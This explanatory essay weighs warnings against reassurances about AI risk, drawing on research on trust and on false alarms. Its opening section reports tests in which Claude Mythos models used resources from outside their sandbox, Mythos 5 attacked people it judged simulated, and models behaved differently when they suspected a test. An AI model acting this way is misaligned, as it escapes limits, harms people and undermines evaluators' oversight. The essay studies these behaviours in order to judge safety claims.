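In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's misalignment as low. It had called the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year, but moved to "low" in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a document published with the model, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, kept the rating and referred readers to the August report for the reasoning. Anthropic deserves credit for raising its estimate without waiting for a catastrophe.

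Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 but still went outside its limits in some scenarios, so the "low" rating has to rest on a judgement that such lapses are unlikely to grow into a catastrophe.

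Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but describes ratings like this one as "a function of vibes" because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. Outside testing by METR (2026) before release did little to settle this question because it studied the model's ability to do AI research, not its tendency to misbehave. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

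Mowshowitz objects more strongly to Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross a separate threshold for automating research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had reassured readers about Opus 5.5 partly by saying that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. If both measure the same thing, METR's range runs from just under a doubling to well over it. An estimate like that can support a warning, because the pace may already have doubled, but not a reassurance, which needs the whole plausible range to be below a doubling.

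The tests of Mythos 5.2's behaviour are also weakened by the model often suspecting that it is being tested. Pogorelec reports that it voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

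A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own results on this question. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript on whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema found almost no information on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

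Suppose a flawed model hides its flaw whenever it suspects it is being tested. The better test in the table would otherwise find 70 percent of flaws. If the model suspects a test 43 percent of the time, that test finds only 40 percent of flaws, and a clean result leaves a 6.3 percent chance of a flaw instead of 3.2 percent. If the model suspects a test 96 percent of the time, the test finds about 3 percent of flaws, and a clean result leaves a 9.7 percent chance, almost the same as before the test. This is a worst case, since a model may notice a test and behave no differently, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 hides a dangerous flaw.

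Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in tests. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves more doubt, because a model that is careful only while watched would behave the same way as a safe one.

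Better training could explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent, but so could greater awareness of tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these made newer models behave better in replays of the July test. Anthropic could narrow the dispute by publishing separate failure rates for runs where the model showed signs of suspecting a test and runs where it didn't. Until then, the sandbox results support "this model misbehaves much less in tests than Mythos 5 did" better than they support "this model will behave well in use".

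Close monitoring could make up for some of this uncertainty about the model's tendencies. But AISI reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Why proof of safety is too much to ask

Nobody can prove that a medicine or a bridge will never hurt anyone. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Regulators approve drugs on such evidence when the benefits are large enough, and then watch for rarer side effects. A rule that blocked everything without proof of safety would also block precautions, since nobody can prove that slowing AI development will do no harm.

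Warnings need evidence too, so someone who warns of a catastrophe should be able to say how it would happen, which steps people have already observed and how likely the rest are. Mythos 5's attack on a developer is evidence that a model can attack outsiders without being told to. The internet takeover that Amodei warned of would require many more steps, which the July test did not demonstrate.

The evidence a reassurance needs therefore depends on what is at stake. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of harm is below the warning threshold C/L (a precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert) takes about

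n = 3L/C

clean trials, provided that each trial is a fair sample of the occasions on which the harm could happen. When a precaution costs a twentieth of the loss, 60 clean trials are enough. At the 0.4 percent threshold for evaluators, it would take 750. Nobody can run 750 trials of a catastrophe, so for the largest harms the argument has to carry weight that the count of trials cannot.

A narrower claim is easier to support. "AI is safe" covers every model, user and year, while "this model, used only to summarise documents, is unlikely to leak them before the next update" covers a set of cases that testers can sample. Engineers can also remove the means of doing harm. A model with no internet connection cannot attack a website, however it behaves. That argument is strong, but somebody has to check that the model is actually disconnected. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its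 transcripts, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic limits its reassurances to a stated period. In its first report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk as of early summer 2025, using evidence mostly from before 20 August. The August 2026 report covers existing models, with a cut-off of 15 July, and lists reasons it may be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. These limits make the conclusions easier to defend, but readers can infer little from them about a stronger model released a few months later.

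### A checklist for judging a reassurance

1. Which model, use and period does the reassurance cover? Treat everything else as unassessed.
2. What does "low" mean as a number or a range? Compare the upper end with the threshold for the cheapest precaution that nobody has yet taken.
3. How many truly different trials did the testers run, and how many failed? If none failed, divide 3 by the number of trials.
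4. What share of known or planted flaws did the same tests find? If nobody knows, a clean result may mean very little.
5. Could the system tell that it was in a test, and did it behave differently when it could?
6. Is there one assumption that, if false, would defeat several safeguards at once? Ask for the evidence behind that assumption first.
7. Who looked for dangers that the developer had not listed? Find out what access they had and whether the developer could edit their conclusions.
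8. What result would make the speaker withdraw the reassurance, and who is looking for it?

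## Anticipating how listeners weigh alarming and reassuring claims

A developer could answer every question on that checklist well, and the public might still believe its critics. Since the 1990s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people give more weight to news of danger than to news of safety. Most of these experiments were about nuclear power, food or pollution, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply to other subjects.

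### Evidence that bad news counts for more

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, reported one of the first experiments on how good and bad news affect trust. He and his colleagues showed 103 people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Some statements were opposites, such as that the plant kept good records or that it kept poor ones. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report a reanalysis of the data in which bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points on a scale from −7 to +7, and good news raised it by an average of 3.07. Slovic called this difference *trust asymmetry*. Falsified records lowered trust the most, and a local board with the authority to close the plant raised it the most.

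Slovic's participants judged managers and were not asked whether a warning was true. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, came closer to that question in three studies of how people react to scientific findings about health. In the first, people trusted research that found a danger more than research that found little danger, however credible the source was. In the second, confidence in the findings rose with the size of the danger. In the third, people had more confidence in animal tests of a food additive when the tests pointed to harm in humans than when they suggested it was harmless.

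People also lean towards the more alarming view when experts disagree. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, gave people conflicting estimates of environmental risks and found that they put too much weight on the higher one, whoever supplied it. Cigarette smokers did this less and more often averaged the two figures, perhaps because they are used to living with alarming evidence.

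Suppose one expert puts a risk at 9 percent and an equally good one puts it at 1 percent. A listener who averages them arrives at 5 percent, while a listener who gives the higher figure three-quarters of the weight arrives at 7 percent. The second expert cannot bring this listener down to 5 percent by giving a lower number, because even an estimate of zero would leave the listener at 6.75 percent.

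People who follow the debate about AI hear many experts disagree. Some warn that advanced AI will kill everyone. But Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, most did not focus on that threat. If listeners treat AI as they treated environmental risks, a few very high estimates will influence them more than the number of experts behind those estimates justifies.

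### When bad news deserves more weight

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1 percent chance of an accident in a given year and a badly run plant has a 10 percent chance. An accident is 10 times as likely at the badly run plant, while a quiet year is only 1.1 times as likely at the well-run one. An accident is therefore much stronger evidence about how a plant is run, and a sensible neighbour should lose much more trust after an accident than they gain after a quiet year.

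In scientific studies of a health risk, as in tests for flaws in AI models, a bad result usually changes the odds more than a clean one does. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's participants may have been roughly allowing for this.

The people who leaned towards the higher of two estimates are harder to defend. Someone who would lose far more from a missed danger than from a false alarm has good reason to act even when the probability is low. But that doesn't justify believing the probability is higher than the evidence suggests, and a person who does both counts the same caution twice.

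If bad news has more influence partly because it tends to be more informative, good news should have more influence when it is more informative too. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, tested this by comparing single events with standing policies, which tell people more because they cover many occasions. On a scale from −3 to +3, a good event at a nuclear plant raised trust by 0.83 points and a good policy by 1.69. Bad events lowered trust by 1.55 points and bad policies by 1.68, so good and bad policies affected trust about equally.

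An AI developer may therefore gain little trust by announcing that a model has caused no incidents this quarter. It might gain more from a permanent rule that lets outsiders block a release, since this resembles the local board that could close the nuclear plant.

### How much depends on what people already think

Slovic's result has another possible explanation. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news agreed with what they believed. If people accept news more readily when it fits their views, they should react more to bad news about an industry they dislike and more to good news about one they like.

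Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, examined this by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the public opposed. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, as in Slovic's experiment. But people with clear views for or against the food interpreted events in line with those views. Only people in the middle behaved as Slovic's theory predicts, giving more weight to bad news even though they had no strong opinion for it to confirm.

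White and Eiser found a larger exception when they attributed the same events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. This reversal came from good policies, and a single bad event still affected trust more than a single good one in both industries. The samples were small, with about 36 people rating the nuclear statements.

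Eiser and White describe similar results for food. Bad news about food colourings had more influence than good news only among people who already disliked colourings, and good news tended to have more influence when the additive was a vitamin. These results cast doubt on how widely Siegrist and Cvetkovich's findings apply, because food additives were one of the topics they studied.

Existing trust also tends to survive new information. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply. People who initially distrusted an industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing either good or bad news. In the nuclear survey, the distrustful respondents considered bad news more informative than good news. A reassurance may therefore have the least effect on the people who most need persuading.

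Even a real disaster may do little to change which people oppose a technology more than others. Eiser and his colleagues surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, including to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away, but people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well.

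### More credit for caution than for accuracy

Eiser and White also report an experiment on the four outcomes in the flood table: hits, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears. They asked 64 people how their trust in a nuclear plant's managers would change after each outcome, once if the managers were open about what had happened and once if they were not.

Managers who treated a situation as dangerous gained 0.37 points of trust on average, while managers who treated it as safe lost trust. Whether they had judged correctly made no significant difference. Trust rose more when managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of an alarm that turned out to be faulty than when they responded to a real danger and reported it openly. Trust fell by far the most when managers treated a real danger as safe and concealed the mistake. It fell much less when they admitted that they had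 been wrong to ignore signs of corrosion before a toxic leak.

A second study found that when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. If the same is true of AI, one company's failed reassurance could make people doubt careful scientists who had nothing to do with it.

Each participant in these experiments reacted to single, imaginary events. Eiser and White expect people to be less forgiving of several false alarms in a row, and they doubt that the pattern holds for every hazard. For example, a police officer who mistakes an innocent person for a suicide bomber and shoots them has also raised a false alarm, but is unlikely to gain trust by it.

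### What the explanations predict for AI

If bad news always has more influence, a warning about AI should be more persuasive than an equally well-supported reassurance, even to people who like the technology. If prior attitudes matter most, warnings should mainly persuade people who are already worried and reassurances should mainly persuade enthusiasts, so giving everyone both messages would push the two groups further apart. Poortinga and Pidgeon's results suggest a mixture, in which warnings have the advantage mainly among the undecided. If informative news has the most influence, an incident such as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software developer should affect all three groups more than months of uneventful use.

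These predictions depend on what different listeners already think. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom also worked in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios picked at random from 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so the averages below are not probabilities.

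| Average rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely to happen within ten years** | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| **Risky** | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| **Useful** | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| **Positive overall** | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts expected more from AI and feared it less than the public did, although even their overall rating was slightly negative. Benefits counted about 3.2 times as much as risks in the experts' overall judgements, compared with about twice as much in the public's. The public also rated it more likely than the experts did that AI will destroy humanity or escape human control.

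An expert who tries out a reassurance on colleagues may therefore get a misleadingly favourable response. But the expert sample was not random. Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 researchers, many from their own networks, and 11 of the 119 they analysed reported only basic knowledge of AI. The survey also measured opinions only once, so it cannot show how either group would respond to a new claim.

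Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of the other two groups. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) likewise reports that AI is not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

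The Wisconsin survey also found that Americans see both risks and benefits in AI. Many of them may be like the people in the middle of Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey, who gave bad news more weight. But people with mixed views are not necessarily undecided, since they can firmly believe both that AI will improve medicine and that it will destroy jobs.

### Experiments with messages about AI

The experiment closest to a direct comparison of warnings and reassurances is about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news (AI could save energy), bad news (AI consumes a great deal of energy) or nothing. Some readers were told the message came from a scientist, and others that it came from a journalist reporting on scientists' work.

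Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to +100. People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. Good news raised that average by 20.5 points, and bad news lowered it by 29.4. Part of the gap may arise because the rating had more room to fall than to rise. Good news moved it 22 percent of the way to the top of the scale, and bad news moved it 27 percent of the way to the bottom.

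On other questions, sometimes bad news had the larger effect and sometimes good news did. Bad news about energy made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, while good news had no clear effect. Good news raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while bad news reduced it by 6.3. The wording may explain both results, because the good news was mostly about energy use in buildings and the bad news was about AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the difference came from the listeners and how much from the texts.

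Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. This does not show that people ignore expertise, since the journalist was passing on scientists' findings. The experiment also did not include a speaker with something to gain, such as an AI company.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) studied warnings of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

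The catastrophic headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, as critics often complain. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result did not recur in the third, larger experiment. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments do not compare a warning with a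 reassurance, because the cheerful headlines described benefits and did not argue that the danger was small.

Longer exposure can change minds more, at least among newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human control rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered them.

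This fits the idea that people without settled views are the easiest to alarm. But the event centered on a warning and had no comparison group, and an audience that starts at 50 percent is unlike the general public. An event about a reassuring book might have moved the newcomers the other way.

People can also accept a warning about timing but draw few conclusions from it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang, who told some Americans that human-level AI might arrive within a few years. These participants predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed.

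Two experiments published in 2026 do not settle whether alarming or reassuring claims about AI change people's minds more. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people in Germany read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. People who read a version that stressed progress trusted AI more than people who read a version that stressed risk. There was no neutral version, so the experiment cannot show which version had the larger effect. Zhang's (2026) data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* come from an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read a social media post from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Every post described a risk, so the experiment did not test reassurance.

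No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to hear an AI expert either warn or reassure them about catastrophic risk. A good test would use the same expert and the same evidence about one AI system. Some participants would hear that the evidence justifies a precaution, others that it does not, and a control group would hear nothing. The researchers would record everyone's attitude to AI beforehand, to distinguish a general preference for bad news from a preference for news that fits their existing views. Until someone runs such a test, any estimate of the warner's advantage in the AI debate must be based on research on other hazards.

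### Believing a warning without acting on it

An expert who warns the public usually wants people to act on the warning as well as believe it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to make people act. They work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and want the public to demand stricter rules for AI. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

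Disbelief seems to be only part of the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in the Seismic Foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings, then rose in August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

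Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Nuclear war is a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* helped to mobilise people against it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover.

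Their evidence shows which messages appeal to people better than it shows what years of extinction warnings have achieved. Without those warnings, the public might have paid even less attention to AI. The argument also dates from November 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, many viral videos were warning about AI, and AI safety groups were recruiting online personalities to make more. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* describes Americans as increasingly seeing AI as a risk, though its polls cannot show whether extinction warnings are the reason.

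Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers. Whether it does depends on which rules people ask for. Age limits on chatbots might protect children, but they would do nothing to stop a swarm of AI agents from taking over the internet.

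## Estimating what a false alarm costs: storms and the 1976 swine flu

On the evening of 29 November 2026, tsunami sirens along the coast of Washington State told people to move to higher ground, although no tsunami was coming. After an earthquake off Alaska, the National Weather Service had warned the area around the Aleutian Islands, and Washington's emergency staff set off their own sirens before they fully understood the message, according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). In the town of Ilwaco, cars jammed the road uphill and there were reports of minor collisions. Matt Lessnau, a city council member, said the mistake had put lives at risk and worried that residents would not trust the sirens next time.

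Officials can count the collisions within days. The *cry-wolf effect*, a fall in response to later warnings, is harder to measure because it shows up only when another warning comes. It is d in the formula for the warning threshold. Researchers have looked for it among people fleeing hurricanes, among tornado victims and in laboratory games, with conflicting results.

### Two hurricanes that turned away

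In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost the same coastal evacuation twice, first for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter began surveying shoppers in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. *Crying Wolf* (1998) reports that 42 percent left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, and that 76 percent made the same choice both times. If the unnecessary trip for Bertha had put people off, fewer should have left for Fran.

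Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase does not rule out a cry-wolf effect. Perhaps 70 percent would have left for Fran if Bertha had struck. The reasons people gave are better evidence. When interviewers asked about the next hurricane, about a third of people said they would leave, 48 percent said it depended, and 21 percent said they would stay. Only a few of those who planned to stay blamed false alarms. More thought their homes were safe, and 81 percent had stayed for both Bertha and Fran.

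Dow did find that people thought poorly of official advice. Only 6 to 8 percent named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the Weather Channel. Dow calls this a loss of credibility, but the survey has no data from before Bertha, so it cannot show that the false alarms caused it. It does suggest that officials' low credibility need not put people in more danger, as long as they have another good source.

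### Tornado deaths

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, counted deaths and injuries instead of relying on what people say. They used American records from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false alarm ratio, roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly bad one, increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

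This is the strongest evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths. It does not show that forecasters should warn less, because fewer warnings would also leave more people with little or no notice. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by reducing one at the expense of the other.

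The records list casualties but not how people responded to the warnings. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other differences between places, but a regression can control only for recorded differences. If tornadoes are harder to forecast in areas where houses are also weaker, the estimated effect of false alarms could include casualties caused by weak houses.

### Asking people what they did

In their telephone interviews after tornadoes and tornado warnings, Trainor and colleagues also asked people whether they had protected themselves. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties with a higher false alarm ratio. Each extra percentage point in the ratio was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of acting. If 60 percent of people would otherwise act, a ratio ten points higher would reduce that to about 55 percent.

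This result gives a rough value for d. Suppose a county has had ten tornado warnings and seven were false. One more false alarm raises its false alarm ratio from 70 to about 73 percent, which on these figures lowers the share of people who act from 60 to 58.7 percent, a drop of about 1.3 percentage points. That is small compared with the losses that would justify great caution in issuing warnings. In the earlier illustration, a 30 percent threshold made sense only if each false alarm destroyed future protection worth a third of the loss at stake. For a 1.3-point drop to destroy that much, the protection from future warnings would have to be worth about 25 times the loss at stake.

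The calculation treats a difference between counties as a change in the same people over time, which may be wrong. The finding is also odd because the actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did, but their impressions of the ratio, which did not match the official count, did not. People may learn to ignore warnings without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way. For instance, hard-to-forecast tornadoes may tend to be weak ones that people have less reason to fear. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" and call for other researchers to check the result.

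Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found more of the links that a cry-wolf effect would require. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy depended partly on the errors that had happened near them. But the survey asked about a hypothetical warning, and people may respond differently to a real one.

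The largest study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost no sign of complacency. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, people guessed that 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false, while the true average for their counties was about 87 percent. Their guesses were unrelated to their county's actual false alarm ratio. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings a county had received predicted whether people had taken action.

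People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought warnings were more accurate. Lim and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice both the accurate warnings and the false alarms, and also take shelter more often.

When the researchers asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, although 44 percent said they would be more critical of later warnings. People also reported much more relief in response to a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. But these answers describe how people expect to behave, and few people like to say they would ignore a tornado. To explain why they had not acted in the past, 459 people said they had not believed the alert was accurate, and 868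 said a previous experience had suggested they were not in danger. Some of those experiences were probably false alarms.

### A laboratory test

Researchers could not choose who received false alarms in any of these studies. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) did choose, using an online game with 2,000 people in Britain. Players had 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten imaginary seasons, and would lose them all if extreme weather came. Before each season they saw a probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60 percent or more, and said how much they would pay for protection.

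For nine seasons, one group of players saw accurate probabilities and another saw forecasts that often exaggerated the danger. The first group had false alarms in 13 percent of seasons and the second in 48 percent, a difference of about three false alarms per player. In the tenth season, everyone received accurate forecasts. Among players who then saw a warning, those whose earlier forecasts had been accurate offered an average of 330 points for protection, while those from the other group offered 305, only about 8 percent less. The false alarms must have caused this difference, because the researchers had decided who got which forecasts.

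The players' experience would have justified a much bigger difference between the groups. About 75 percent of warnings came true in the accurate group, compared with about 42 percent in the other. A player who relied only on that record to maximize average winnings would have offered about 370 points in the accurate group and 210 in the other. Most players seem to have kept trusting the probability they were shown. An earlier experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn also suggests that giving a number weakens the cry-wolf effect.

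A third group received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. These players offered more points than the accurate group when they saw no warning, which makes sense, but they also offered more, 349 points, when they saw one. Being caught unprepared seems to have made them more cautious in general.

The game is good evidence that false alarms reduce response. It is weaker evidence about how much they would reduce it in a real emergency, because the game lasted only about ten minutes and nobody could be hurt.

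### A siren that nobody believes

Carnation, Washington, a town of just over 2,000 people, lies downstream of the Tolt dam. If the dam failed, a wave 30 feet high could reach the town. In July 2020 the warning siren went off, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents fled, got stuck in traffic and called relatives to say goodbye, until word spread that a crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) reports that the siren had given eight false alarms by March 2024, including one after the city of Seattle, which owns the dam, replaced the system.

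Carnation's mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that "nobody's coming up". Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first alarm, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test.

Given the odds, it is reasonable for residents to wait and check. Suppose the dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in any year and the siren goes off by mistake twice a year. Only about one unscheduled siren in 20,000 would then be real. But residents have at most an hour to escape, so if they stopped to check a real one, the delay could kill them. A better forecast of the dam's condition would hardly help, because the false alarms come from faults in the siren.

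These are a few people's accounts, and not everyone drew the same lesson. The director of the local senior centre said the first alarm had left its staff better prepared to evacuate. After Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced an incoming missile in 2018, at least one resident told researchers he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would take more precautions next time.

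### Why the results differ

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | Two evacuations of one coast | Reported evacuation | More people left the second time |
| Simmons and Sutter | Areas with different false alarm ratios | Deaths and injuries | 12 to 29% more deaths per standard deviation |
| Trainor and colleagues | Counties with different ratios | Action in a recent event | About 18% lower odds per ten points |
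| Ripberger and colleagues | People who perceived more or fewer errors | Trust and intended action | Lower trust, weaker intentions |
| Lim and colleagues | Counties with different ratios | Action in a past event | No effect found |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Randomly chosen groups | Points offered for protection | 8% less after about three extra false alarms |

Chance alone does not explain the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio lowered the odds of acting by about 18 percent. The margins of error in Lim and colleagues' study range from a 6 percent fall to a 15 percent rise, which excludes an 18 percent fall.

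The two studies' results may differ partly because of what each measured. Trainor and colleagues asked about an event within the past month. Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a past tornado, and they acknowledge that memory may have distorted the answers. People who took shelter probably remember the tornado better than people who didn't. The two surveys also covered different regions, and the later one came after mobile phone alerts had become common.

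The studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is larger for tornado warnings than for hurricane evacuations. Yet a family can shelter from a tornado in a few minutes at no expense, while leaving the coast for a hurricane may mean days away from work and a hotel bill. The burden of obeying should matter too, but it cannot be the main explanation for the difference.

A better candidate is whether people learn that an alarm was false, and why. Everyone in South Carolina could watch on television as Fran approached and then turned north, so the evacuation did not look foolish when the storm missed them. Tornado warnings usually end without explanation. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, which may be why people guess so badly. In Carnation, everyone learned that the alarm was false and that there had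 never been any danger.

This explanation fits the hurricanes, the dam and the laboratory game, in which players saw the outcome of every season. It does not explain how false alarms could have raised tornado deaths among people who barely noticed the alarms. No one has run a field study comparing explained false alarms with unexplained ones. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open because doing so can reduce scepticism. Washington's emergency division followed that advice in November by accepting the blame within a day, but we won't know whether residents will still move to high ground until the next real tsunami warning.

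### The epidemic that never came

People lose an evening to a false storm siren, but the response to a false alarm can also injure them. In 1976, the United States responded to a warning about swine flu with a vaccination program that injured some of the people it was meant to protect.

That January, flu spread among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and in February a young soldier died. Laboratories found a virus related to the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Thirteen soldiers had confirmed cases, and blood tests suggested about 230 had caught the new virus. Nobody found it spreading outside the base.

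David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, had little time because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed months to make enough for the following winter. In March, Sencer told the government that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford agreed and asked Congress for $135 million.

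Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision for the government and found, in their report *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), that the scientists involved had privately put the chance of an epidemic at anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. Nobody had made them compare their numbers or give them to the president. The warning also became more certain as it moved up the government. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that projections showed the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

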